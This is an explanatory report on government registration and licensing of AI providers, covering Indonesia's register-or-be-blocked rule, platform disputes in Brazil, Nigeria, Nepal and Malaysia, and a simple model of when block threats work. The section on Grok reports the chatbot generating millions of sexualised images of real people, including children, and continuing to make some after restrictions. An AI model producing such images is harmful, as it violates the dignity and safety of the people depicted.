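# Registration and licensing of AI providers: safety leverage and censorship risk

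## What registration and licensing are, and what they are meant to achieve

Registration and licensing are two ways for a state to control who does business on its territory. A company that registers gives the authorities its name, its address and any other details the law requires. A company that needs a licence may not start operating until an authority permits it. Governments have long used both on taverns, doctors, banks and broadcasters, and many now require online platforms such as social networks, search engines and messaging services to register. In some countries, the authorities order network operators or app stores to block platforms that fail to do so.

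Since 2023, senators, researchers and several AI companies have proposed licences for the most capable AI models, and a few governments have begun to approve models or hold them back, sometimes without a statute that provides for it. A state that can shut out providers that refuse its terms may be able to use that power to make AI safer, but it may also use it for other purposes, including censorship. An official who can stop a dangerous chatbot can probably also stop an irritating one, so it makes sense to hold claims about the safety benefit and the censorship risk to the same standard of evidence.

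### From notification to licence

The lightest duty is notification, which means that someone who starts an activity informs the authorities and carries on without waiting for an answer. Miklós Haraszti, then the media-freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, wanted newspaper registration to work this way (OSCE, 2007). Owners would tell the authorities that a new paper existed, and officials would have no discretion over whether it appeared.

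Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, describe registration as a filing, often with a fee, that people generally have to make before they begin an activity and then keep up to date, or face fines or other penalties. Car registration is a familiar example. The main purpose is to let the government know who is doing what. For AI, Guha and colleagues add that registration can help an official who receives two reports of a misbehaving model tell whether they concern the same one.

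New York will soon have a register of this kind for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The statutory text published by the New York State Senate requires a large developer to file a statement with its identity, its principal place of business and every office it has in the state. If the developer or its ultimate parent is closely held, it must also name everyone who owns five percent or more. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change materially. The act puts other obligations on developers, but the statement gives the state only identifying information.

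A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, uses the example of English alehouses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). In 1552 Parliament required alehouses to have licences to control "abuses and disorders", and licence holders were responsible for what happened inside. Modern pub licensing still works this way, with an authority that decides who may run a pub and sets the terms they must follow.

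Certification is narrower. It is a finding that a product or person meets a set standard. Wheeler's favourite example from the FCC is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that giggled when touched. Its electronics gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the commission's criteria for such signals. Certification did not cover the rest of the toy's design.

A local representative is a person or office inside the country whom the state can serve with orders, fine or prosecute. Indonesia's 2020 regulation on online services includes rules on local contact persons, which the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 examined in *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021). The country's communications ministry has since been reviewing rules that could require global platforms to open offices there, according to Antara News' *Indonesia may require global digital platforms to open local offices* (2026).

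### When registration amounts to a licence

The terms "registration" and "licensing" do not reliably indicate what a law does. Guha and colleagues point out that US regulators do not clearly separate the two. In their example, a manufacturer "registers" a pesticide, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs its costs and benefits and decides whether to approve it. A scheme is licensing if the authority can reject an application, even if the law calls it registration.

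A registration duty can also become a licence through its penalty, even where officials accept every form. A fine for late filing leaves the service running, but a block stops the operator from doing business until it has satisfied the state. In Indonesia, for example, the ministry can suspend a service, revoke its registration certificate or, as the ultimate sanction, block it, and a blocked operator has to apply in writing to regain access, according to Hogan Lovells' *Indonesian regulator set clearer terms for internet platforms* (2021). Alia Yofira, a researcher on technology and human rights, told Global Voices in *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) that Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, was blocked because it refused to register.

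The same duty already applies to AI. In November 2025 the ministry notified 25 unregistered services, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, and one of its directors general called registration "not merely administrative", according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia*. The purposes of an earlier demand that OpenAI register ChatGPT were taxation and content supervision, according to Coconuts' *ChatGPT must register in Indonesia or face ban, IT Ministry says*, and neither involves testing whether the model is dangerous.

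In a 2003 joint declaration, the free-expression officials of the UN, the OSCE and the Organization of American States objected most to press registration systems that allow discretion to refuse registration, impose substantive conditions, or are supervised by a body that is not independent of government. A safety licence for AI would have the first two features by design, because an agency that could neither refuse an unsafe model nor set conditions for it would be useless. A legislature could remove only the third, by making the agency independent. It would have to limit the other two by writing narrow grounds for refusal and letting applicants challenge decisions in court.

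### What a state can reach

How much a provider is harmed when a state refuses to register or license it depends on where the provider is. Market-access leverage comes from being able to shut a provider out of a country's market. Indonesia has this leverage over OpenAI. If it blocked the company, OpenAI would lose its Indonesian customers, but its laboratories would be unaffected. Home-state leverage comes from having a provider's staff, assets or computers within the state's jurisdiction. The United States has this leverage over OpenAI and can enforce its laws against the company's managers and property wherever the customers live.

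The difference matters because some of the danger arises before a model has any customers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into assembling hardware, training and deployment, and suggests that each could need a licence. Microsoft might need one for a data centre, and OpenAI one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith argues that rules on deployment alone would come too late for certain risks, since a rival country could steal a model from a poorly secured computing cluster during training. A state that is only a customer has no access to that cluster. It could make permission to deploy depend on how the developer trained the model, another design Smith mentions, but it would then rely on documents or inspections that the company agreed to provide.

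A local representative narrows the gap a little, because officials have somebody to fine or arrest, but the computers are still abroad. Governments have mostly used market-access leverage on foreign platforms, whereas the licence proposed in Washington in 2023, which made AI licensing a public issue, would have relied chiefly on home-state leverage.

### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences, along with tests for dangerous abilities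 and independent audits. He said the scheme was meant for much more powerful models than those that existed then. Microsoft soon backed licences for "highly capable" models, as Axios reported, while IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To keep their licences, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, data governance, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting. Congress did not enact the framework, but newer bills are now pending.

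Within days of the hearing, Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, called licences for AI or social media "a backhanded attempt to license speech" in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. It asked whether GIPPR, a chatbot from the conservative search engine TUSK, would get a licence, and it accused Altman of wanting rules that a rich incumbent could afford and a start-up could not. Supporters' reply was that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, a point that AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes from a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. Smith favours acting before release because some harms could be so severe that liability, which applies only afterwards, is a poor substitute. That is a good argument for licensing reactors, but much of the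 disagreement between the two sides is about whether it also applies to a machine that writes text.

### Two tests for the evidence

Altman's hope and the critics' fear were both forecasts, and each needs a test before anyone can check it against what governments have done.

Safety leverage is the ability to make a provider take a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe and that it would not otherwise have taken. Assessing any case therefore means asking whether the provider took such a measure and whether it would have done so anyway.

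Registration requirements can improve conduct, but they don't guarantee it. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that such requirements reduced misreporting by hedge funds. They also cite a study of clinical trials, whose sponsors must record results in a federal database. Almost 55 percent of the trials in the sample violated the reporting rules, even though penalties could run to thousands of dollars a day. Officials had avoided punishing anyone.

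The second part of the test is harder to pass. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent well over six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it. If a licence had required six months of such work, OpenAI would have complied and the agency could have reported a success, but GPT-4 would have been no safer. The same rule might have had leverage over a more hurried competitor. Evidence of whether a rule caused a change includes when the company made the change, what it had already planned, and whether it made the same change in countries without the rule.

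The parallel test for political control is whether officials used the power to suppress criticism, punish an opponent or favour an ally. Here too, a power on paper shows only that officials could act. The question about GIPPR was fair in 2023, but nobody had refused GIPPR anything, and a hypothetical refusal is no better evidence than a hypothetical safety gain. Raising costs for small firms is also not enough to count as favouring an ally. Wheeler's essay for Brookings describes how broadcast licences gradually came to protect the businesses that held them instead of the public interest. That is a serious drawback of licensing, but it becomes political control only when officials choose the winners for their loyalty.

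Some cases will meet the tests for both safety leverage and censorship. A government might order a provider to stop its model from making sexual images of real people and use the same order to remove cartoons of the prime minister. Both effects would count, and the safety benefit would not excuse the censorship. Both can also be hard to detect, because a company that fears losing its licence may drop a risky feature or a rude joke about a minister without anyone outside hearing of it.

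### Platforms as a guide to AI

Licences for frontier AI have almost no history, so the best evidence on the narrow question of whether the threat of a block changes a technology company's behaviour comes from platform registration. Over years of platform registration, some governments have carried out their threats and others have backed down, while some companies have complied and others have held out or left. The two systems also share some mechanisms, as the Indonesian letter to OpenAI shows.

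AI providers are less like platforms when it comes to content, because a platform hosts what its users say, while a model generates its own output. Altman told the senators, "This is not social media," and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who also testified, distinguished reproducing content from generating it. If a state orders a platform to remove a post, the post's author may notice and publish it elsewhere. But when a provider changes a model's answers on a state's orders, no author is there to complain, and everyone who asks gets the changed answer. A state could therefore have more control over content with AI than with platforms. It could also have more control over danger, because the provider built the model and can retrain it.

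American lawyers disagree over whether the US Constitution protects AI output as speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it does, both because people have a right to receive information and because a company's choices of training data and guardrails resemble an editor's. Salib (2024) argues that it does not. A court that agreed with Salib would leave a licensing agency much freer to regulate AI output.

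Only a few firms can train frontier models, so a regulator can find them easily, but most countries are home to none of them and can bargain only with access to their markets. Below the frontier there are many more providers, and the situation is closer to that of websites. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote in 2023. Many are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Wheeler compares their users to pirate broadcasters, such as one the FCC found running a station from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

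A ministry can see whether a platform has obeyed an order to register, pay tax or delete a page. A safety agency would have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone can set a good standard for that without knowing how the model will be used. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but a general-purpose model has no single task, and its developers may update it a month after the agency has approved it.

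## How a register-or-be-blocked rule works: Indonesia

Under Indonesia's register-or-be-blocked rule, the government can block users in the country from accessing a service if its operator does not register. The Ministry of Communication and Informatics, now the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), issued the rule in November 2020 as *Regulation of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Number 5 of 2020*. The ministry has invoked it against payment companies, airlines, an encyclopedia and at least one frontier AI developer.

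### Who has to register

The duty falls on "private electronic system operators", and the category is enormous. An operator can be a company or an individual. It has to register if it runs a website, portal or app for any of six purposes:

- selling goods or services
- handling financial transactions
- delivering paid digital content
- carrying communication, from email to social media
- running a search engine or supplying text, sound, images, video or games
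- processing personal data to serve the public in connection with electronic transactions

AI is not on the list, but ChatGPT fits the fifth purpose easily, since it supplies text and images on request.

Foreign operators of any size must register if they provide a service in Indonesia, do business there, or have a system that people there use. Read literally, the last condition would cover a hobbyist's forum in Portugal with one reader in Indonesia. No ministry could enforce so broad a rule against everyone it covers, so officials have to choose whom to pursue.

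### What the operator files

Most of the form describes the operator and its system. The operator gives the system's name, sector, web address and server details, its business model, and a short description of what the system does. It also lists the personal data it processes and where it processes and stores data. A foreign operator adds the identity of its head or another responsible person, and its domicile details or certificate of incorporation in a sworn Indonesian translation. It also reports its number of users in Indonesia and the value of its transactions from there. Those two figures are useful to a tax office, and they also give the ministry a rough idea of how much a block would cost the company.

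The form also covers the operator's duties to keep information secure, protect personal data and test its system. The official Indonesian text, Kemenkominfo's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Nomor 5 Tahun 2020* (2020), uses the term *uji kelaikan* for this test, which checks whether a system is fit for use. The test is the form's closest equivalent to a safety requirement, but the regulation sets no pass mark and leaves the test's content to other laws.

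The most important item is a statement guaranteeing that the operator will give the authorities access to its system and data for supervision and law enforcement.

Once the application is complete, the minister issues a registration certificate and adds the operator to a public list. The regulation gives no ground for refusing a complete and correct application. At this stage the scheme is closer to the notification that Haraszti wanted for newspapers than to a licence, and officials get most of their discretion later.

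### What the operator has to accept

Every operator must keep prohibited content off its system. The ministry's regulation defines three kinds: content that breaks any law, content that causes public unrest and disturbs public order, and content that shows people how to reach other prohibited material. A ministry or state agency decides what counts as causing unrest.

An operator has 24 hours to comply with a removal order, or four in urgent cases, which are terrorism, child pornography and content that causes unrest. A platform that hosts user posts and misses the deadline faces fines and up to three warning letters, and then a block. If the complaint came from a member of the public, the minister may order the block after considering the operator's reasons. If it came from another ministry, the police or a court, the minister must order the block, and the regulation gives the operator no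 equivalent hearing. A ministry that wants something removed must supply a legal analysis, a screenshot and a link, but it does not need a court order.

Komdigi's own lawyers called the unrest clause a *pasal karet*, or rubber clause, because officials could stretch it to many meanings, which left the law uncertain. Their 2025 evaluation of the regulation, *Laporan Hasil Evaluasi Peraturan Perundang-undangan Bidang Komunikasi dan Informasi*, recommended changing the wording. But it also rated the regulation's clarity problems as few and of small impact, and concluded that revising it was "less urgent". The ministry has since gone further with the short deadline in a newer decree on four-hour removals, No. 127 of 2026. In October 2026 it was defending the decree and denied that the aim was to silence the public (Berlian, 2026, *Komdigi Tegaskan Aturan Takedown 4 Jam Bukan untuk Membungkam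 Masyarakat*). People whose content is removed can file an objection (Hutasoit, 2026, *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara*).

The operator must also give the state access to its data. A ministry can request data, or access to the system itself, for supervision if it states its legal basis and purpose. The operator then has five calendar days to comply, and it must appoint a contact person living in Indonesia to handle these requests. Police investigating a crime that carries at least two years in prison can obtain subscriber details and traffic data (who contacted whom, when and from where) without going to a judge, but they need a district court's ruling to obtain the content of messages. An operator that refuses access can face a warning, suspension, a block or the loss of its registration.

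Nearly all these duties apply to private operators whether or not they have registered. On paper, OpenAI had them from the day Indonesians began using ChatGPT. Registration adds a written promise to comply and names a person whom officials can hold to it. A company that has signed that promise will also find it harder to argue that Indonesian rules do not apply to it.

### From notice to block, and back

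The regulation's only sanction for an operator that never registers is a block, which the minister orders and internet service providers carry out. The operator is not entitled to a warning first. An operator that registered but gave false information or let it go out of date faces a written warning, then suspension, and finally a block with loss of registration.

In practice, the ministry writes to unregistered operators before blocking them, often more than once. It may also grant extensions or block only part of a service. But these steps are discretionary, so officials can be patient with one company and quick to block another.

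An operator blocked for failing to register regains access by registering, and the minister has no discretion to refuse. An operator blocked over content must send a written request, a scan of the responsible person's identity card, proof that the content has been removed, and either a recommendation from a ministry or the police, or a final court order. The minister must act on a complete request within 48 hours, but may refuse to restore a system that the ministry has already blocked more than three times.

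### The campaigns of 2022 to 2026

The original deadline for registration was six months after the regulation took effect. The ministry postponed it to allow for a new online licensing system, and in June 2022 published the *Private Electronic System Operators Registration Guideline* (Kominfo, 2022) for foreign companies. At the end of July 2022, it imposed the first big blocks, cutting off PayPal, Yahoo, the games store Steam and several other services that had not registered. It reopened PayPal the next day so that customers could withdraw their money, and restored Steam within the week, after its owner had registered.

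In May 2025 the ministry threatened to block 36 more operators, including Apple, Google's app store, Nike, KLM and the McDonald's app. Twenty-three had not registered and 13 had failed to update their details, according to *Indonesia targets 36 unregistered private PSE for possible ban* (Febiola, 2025). (PSE is the Indonesian abbreviation for an electronic system operator.) The 25 operators that the ministry notified in November 2025 included OpenAI, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Wikimedia, several hotel chains and the Indonesian website of Nivea, according to the full list in VOI.

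In the next round, the ministry warned 25 operators, including the exercise app Strava (CNN Indonesia, 2026, *Strava dan 24 PSE Belum Registrasi, Terancam Diblokir Komdigi*). By the deadline of 3 July 2026, 22 had not registered and the other three had only promised to comply (Sihombing, *Kemkomdigi Keluarkan Surat Peringatan untuk 22 PSE yang Belum Mendaftar*). The ministry gave the 22 a final warning, with a deadline of 13 July. They included the hotel group Accor (Untari, 2026, *Komdigi Beri Peringatan Terakhir, 22 PSE Terancam Diblokir di 13 Juli*), which had already received a notice the previous November. Accor seems to have ignored the ministry for almost eight months without having its website blocked.

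The ministry had more success in September. On the 16th it wrote to 25 operators, 23 of them Indonesian and many in transport, and gave them six days to register (Almira, 2026, *25 PSE Privat Terancam Diblokir jika Tak Daftar ke Komdigi, Apa Saja?*). By the 27th, 16 had registered, two had promised to, and seven had done neither. Those seven had until 1 October (Almira, 2026, *7 PSE Terancam Diblokir Komdigi Karena Belum Daftar, Apa Saja?*).

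### How many register after a warning

In September, the registration rate was 64 percent within 11 days of the letter. In July, it was at most 12 percent by the first deadline, counting all three promises as registrations. The two rounds together produced between 16 and 19 registrations out of 50, or roughly a third. The final share is probably higher, since some of the others may have registered later.

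The September average combines two different results: 16 of the 23 Indonesian companies the ministry had written to had registered, but neither of the two foreign companies had. Shopify had promised to register, and Secret Industries had not responded to the ministry's satisfaction. Two companies are far too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern is what one would expect, because Indonesia has home-state leverage over a local bus company but only market-access leverage over a foreign company. It also has only market-access leverage over most of the world's frontier AI developers.

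These rates cover only the operators the ministry chose to write to, and it chose very different groups each time. The behavior of domestic transport firms is little guide to how American software companies would behave. The rates also leave out any operator that registered early because it feared a letter, and to that extent they understate the rule's effect.

Registration may also leave a company's conduct unchanged. When a bus company files the form, the ministry learns its web address and who its responsible manager is, and the company goes on selling tickets as before. The number of registrations is therefore evidence that the ministry can get companies to register, but not that it can make their services safer.

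### Wikimedia: a partial block, then registration

Wikimedia publicly resisted the longest, and its case is the best documented. The ministry first wrote to the foundation on 14 November 2025 and granted three extensions, according to a ministry timeline carried by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (APSN, 2026). On 25 February 2026 it blocked auth.wikimedia.org, the login address. Anyone could still read Wikipedia, but nobody could log in or open an account, as VOI's *Kemkomdigi Restricts Wikimedia Features because the Foundation Has Not Registered PSE* (2026) reported. Yofira described this block to Global Voices. It effectively stopped Indonesian volunteers from editing or uploading, according to The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia restriction sparks digital rights, free knowledge concerns* (2026). The block put pressure on the foundation without affecting the much larger number of people who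 only read.

That was not enough, and on 15 April the ministry threatened to block all of Wikimedia's services, including Wikipedia, unless it registered within seven working days. The ministry pointed out that registration was free and that non-profits also had to register, according to RRI's *Indonesia Threatens to Block Wikipedia Over PSE Registration Deadline* (2026). The two sides met on 23 April. Two days later the foundation called the meeting "very constructive", and it agreed to register, according to The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia complies with govt's registration after blackout threat* (2026).

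Accounts differ on whether Wikimedia then completed its registration. The Jakarta Post's *Wikimedia completes Indonesia registration under threat of ban* (2026) reported that the foundation had completed the registration it needed. In RRI's *Following Indonesian Regulations, Wikimedia Finally Enters the PSE Registration* (2026), the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, spoke only of a first stage, the submission of documents. The foundation's own statement, summarised in VOI's *Wikimedia Foundation Has Registered PSE, Komdigi Unblocks Wikipedia* (2026), largely explains the difference. Wikimedia completed the Wikipedia app's registration on 30 April, but technical problems with the registration system had delayed the website's. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs confirmed Wikimedia's registration* (2026) also dates the ministry's confirmation to 30 April.

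The timing strongly suggests that Wikimedia agreed to register because of the threat to block Wikipedia as a whole. It had avoided registering for five and a half months, through the letter, the extensions and two months of the login block, and then agreed within ten days of the threat. But registration is all that the threat clearly achieved. Critics of the rule worried less about the registration form than about the duty to remove content that causes unrest, which matters a good deal to an encyclopedia with articles on Indonesian politics.

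### Cloudflare and Reddit: changes without registration

Cloudflare sells security and delivery services to other websites. *Cloudflare services may be blocked, govt warns* (Tasyarani, 2025) reports that more than 76 percent of about 10,000 gambling sites the ministry had blocked were using Cloudflare, which hid their addresses and helped them evade the blocks. The ministry threatened to block Cloudflare but promised to be "proportional", because many public and commercial services in Indonesia also depend on it. A full block would have hurt many Indonesians who use those services.

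The two sides then held an online meeting. According to the ministry, Cloudflare said it would study the registration rules further and offered a special channel for officials to report content. The ministry welcomed the channel and repeated that Cloudflare still had to register. VOI's headline, *Komdigi Receives Cloudflare Audience, Agrees To Comply With Indonesian Regulations*, suggests a firmer commitment than the ministry described. Public reporting since then shows neither a registration nor a block.

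The government blocked the discussion site Reddit in 2015 because of its content, five years before the regulation existed. The ministry restored access in July 2026 after Reddit removed illegal material, mostly gambling and pornography, and made some of its content unavailable to users in Indonesia, according to Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026). Reddit had still not registered, and the ministry said it had to.

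In both cases, a company that had not registered gave or offered the ministry help with content. Wikimedia's case was the reverse. Registering and changing conduct are separate, and the ministry was willing to wait for registration when its concern was gambling.

### OpenAI and what the form reveals about AI

OpenAI's case is the least clear of the four. Public reports do not establish whether the company registered after the ministry's letter of November 2025, and they mention no block of ChatGPT for failing to do so. OpenAI was not in the September 2026 round, which could mean either that it had registered or that the ministry had decided to leave it alone.

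Under the regulation, the ministry would learn from a completed form OpenAI's legal identity, the person responsible, the servers' addresses and locations, how the company makes money and what personal data it handles. The ministry would also get a short description of what ChatGPT does, the number of Indonesians who use it and how much they pay. All of that would help an official who wanted to tax the company or send it a removal order.

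The form has no fields for the model's training methods, dangerous capabilities, test results or incidents since release. The ministry blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after it had produced sexualised images, a risk the ministry would not have learned about from a completed form.

The regulation offers one possible way to get better information. When a ministry requests access to a system, the operator may respond with the results of an inspection or audit whose scope the ministry has set. An official could in principle use this to ask OpenAI for an audit of ChatGPT's safeguards. The official would need to know what to ask for, and another law would have to give the ministry authority over the subject. OpenAI would have five days to reply, which is enough time to send an existing report but hardly enough to test a frontier model. The ministry's notice of November 2025 did not mention an audit.

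An operator must also report changes to the details it has filed. But OpenAI could replace the model behind ChatGPT with a far more capable one without having to report it, as long as the web address, business model and other filed details stayed the same.

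## When the threat of a block makes a provider comply

A provider threatened with a block has to weigh losing the market against what it would lose by complying. The two can be compared in a small model, using illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones for any company.

### A model of the bargain

Let V be the value of the country's market to the provider and c the cost of complying with the demand. Let s be the cost of the precedent, meaning what the provider expects to lose when other governments ask for the same thing. Let q be the chance that the state imposes a block and keeps it in place. Finally, let e be the share of use that survives a block because people get round it. A lasting block costs the provider (1 − e)V, so the threat of one costs it q(1 − e)V on average. The provider complies when

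c + s < q(1 − e)V

If V is 100, q is 0.6 and e is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.7 × 100, or 42. The provider will accept a demand that costs it 30 in total but refuse one that costs 50, even though the market is worth 100.

The provider's estimate of q can change during a dispute. Once a state has blocked the service and shown that it will maintain the block, that estimate approaches 1 and the limit rises from 42 toward 70. A company that refused a demand costing 50 may therefore accept it a few weeks into the block.

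A form costs little to fill in, so even a small country may be able to get one from a provider. Redesigning a product is expensive, and it costs about the same whichever government asks. If a safety change costs 100 and the provider would spend at most 42 to avoid a block in one country, that country cannot obtain the change alone. Three such countries might succeed together, because the provider would spend up to 126 to avoid all three blocks and has to make the change only once. However, the provider could also build a cheaper version that works only in the countries that insist.

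A block also hurts the state that imposes it. Businesses lose customers, families lose a way to talk, and voters may blame the government. A state will block a service only if it can withstand that harm, and a provider that thinks the state cannot will put q close to zero.

The model leaves out pride and ideology, which matter when a company has an outspoken owner. Outsiders also cannot observe s or q, so they can easily fit the model to any outcome afterwards. A fairer test is whether providers comply more often with less burdensome demands, and whether threats work better when the state would lose little by carrying them out.

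### Brazil and X, 2024

The dispute between X and Brazil's Supreme Court began when Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. Elon Musk, who owns X, called this censorship. On 17 August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes demanded that X name a new one, and when it did not, he ordered a nationwide block on 30 August. A panel of five justices unanimously upheld the order three days later.

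X began to give in after about three weeks. It named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines, about $5 million. Moraes restored access on 8 October, 39 days after he ordered the block.

Brazil was one of X's larger markets, with more than 20 million users. The judges were not elected, so angry users could do little to them. To discourage people from evading the block, the court threatened anyone who reached X through a virtual private network with a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Many users could also switch to a rival site. Bluesky gained more than two million users within days, and X could not be sure of getting them back.

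X's change of mind fits the model well, since the demands had hardly changed but the block had lasted. But the court had also put pressure on X by freezing the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's company SpaceX, to secure payment of the fines. A foreign company with no assets in Brazil would have been harder to pressure.

### Nigeria and Twitter, 2021–22

In June 2021 Twitter (now X) deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened separatists with a reminder of Nigeria's civil war. Two days later the government announced that it was suspending Twitter, accusing the company of letting people use the platform to undermine the country. Network operators cut access on 5 June, and the government lifted the block on 13 January 2022, after 222 days.

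According to the Nigerian government, Twitter had agreed to set up a legal entity in the country, appoint a representative, pay tax and give officials a channel for reporting content. The president's post stayed deleted. The demands were no harsher than Brazil's, but the dispute lasted more than five times as long. The most likely reason is that Nigeria was worth much less to Twitter in advertising. The company had recently chosen Ghana, a far smaller country, for its first African team.

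The government could also tolerate the block unusually well. Young Nigerians had used Twitter in 2020 to organise protests against police brutality, so some officials may have benefited from its absence. A government that likes a block can threaten one more credibly, but the bargain is weaker because the government has less reason to lift the block when the company complies. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled the suspension unlawful in July 2022, six months after it had ended.

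### Nepal, September 2025

In late August 2025, Nepal's government gave social media companies seven days to register, name a local contact and appoint people to handle complaints. TikTok and a few others had already registered, but most of the big American platforms had not. On 4 September the government ordered network operators to block 26 unregistered platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X.

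Protesters marched in Kathmandu on 8 September, and security forces killed 19 people that day. The government dropped the ban that night, four days after imposing it, without getting the registrations it had wanted. The next day crowds set parliament on fire, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The government's fall had causes other than the ban. Before the ban began, young Nepalis were already sharing posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children, and corruption was a central complaint of the march. The protests also grew after the ban ended, when people were angry about the killings. The ban probably brought the protest forward and made it larger, but it is impossible to say how many people would have marched without it.

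The episode still shows how a state can misjudge the consequences of a block. Brazil had left rival platforms open when it blocked one, but Nepal blocked nearly all the popular ones at once, in a country where many families rely on such apps to talk to relatives working abroad. The companies had refused a demand that was easy to meet. They may have doubted that the government would carry out the threat, or worried more about the precedent than about the Nepali market. TikTok had reason to take the threat more seriously, because Nepal had blocked it for nine months in 2023 and 2024.

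### Malaysia and the platforms that did not apply

Malaysia announced in 2024 that social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country would need a licence from 1 January 2025. Operating without one was punishable by a fine of up to 500,000 ringgit (over $100,000) and up to five years in prison.

By the deadline, TikTok and the Chinese messaging service WeChat had licences, and Telegram and Meta were at various stages of applying. X had not applied and said it had fewer than eight million users in Malaysia. Google had not applied for YouTube and questioned how the rules classified video-sharing services. The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), said it would check X's figures and insisted that Google had to comply, but it blocked neither X nor YouTube.

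Instead, the government dropped the need to apply, and since 1 January 2026 it has treated every service above the threshold as licensed. This avoided a fight over YouTube that would have hurt Malaysians as well as Google. But because companies now hold the licence without applying, it no longer keeps anyone out and has become a way to attach duties to large platforms.

Those duties have since become more demanding. Two codes under Malaysia's Online Safety Act took effect on 1 June 2026, and a month later the communications ministry was still assessing whether licensed platforms complied (The Star, *Comms ministry assessing social media platforms' compliance with Online Safety Act*, 2026). Officials told platforms to check children's ages against government documents such as identity cards. The companies balked, apparently over privacy (The Star, *Malaysia was confident in its social media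 ban*, 2026), although they faced penalties of up to 10 million ringgit (The Star, *Fahmi*, 2026).

Checking every user's identity changes how a service works and probably drives some users away. Malaysia had more trouble getting platforms to adopt these checks than getting most of them to start their licence applications, as the model would predict. The government has also asked each licensed platform for a written online safety plan by 28 December, which is an easier request to meet, according to The Star's *Licensed platform service providers must submit online safety plans by Dec 28* (2026).

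### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026

The nearest case to AI safety began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is made by xAI, another of Musk's companies, and it posted the results publicly from its own X account. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Of these 4.4 million, it estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000.

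On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines also blocked it, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026). Blocking a chatbot with several good substitutes was much easier for these governments than blocking all of X would have been.

X had already limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. This restriction applied to all users. X also said it would stop people from generating such images of real people in countries where they were illegal, and that xAI was preparing similar limits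 for the separate Grok app.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after blocking it for 12 days. Its regulator had met X two days earlier and relied on the company's explanations and "initial assurances", according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). Indonesia began restoring access on 1 February, after 22 days. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the company had written to the communications minister listing stronger technical safeguards, restrictions on some features, tighter internal rules and an incident procedure, and the ministry threatened to block Grok again if it found violations.

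VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* describes these as steps that X said it had already taken and that the ministry would verify. The letter may therefore have only described the changes made in mid-January. Indonesia also gave up some of its leverage by reopening the service before it had finished checking the steps.

### Whether the change held

The number of these images on X did fall. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of the Grok account's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the end of December to less than a tenth by 13 and 14 January. But the limits were patchy. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that its app and website still made sexual images in private.

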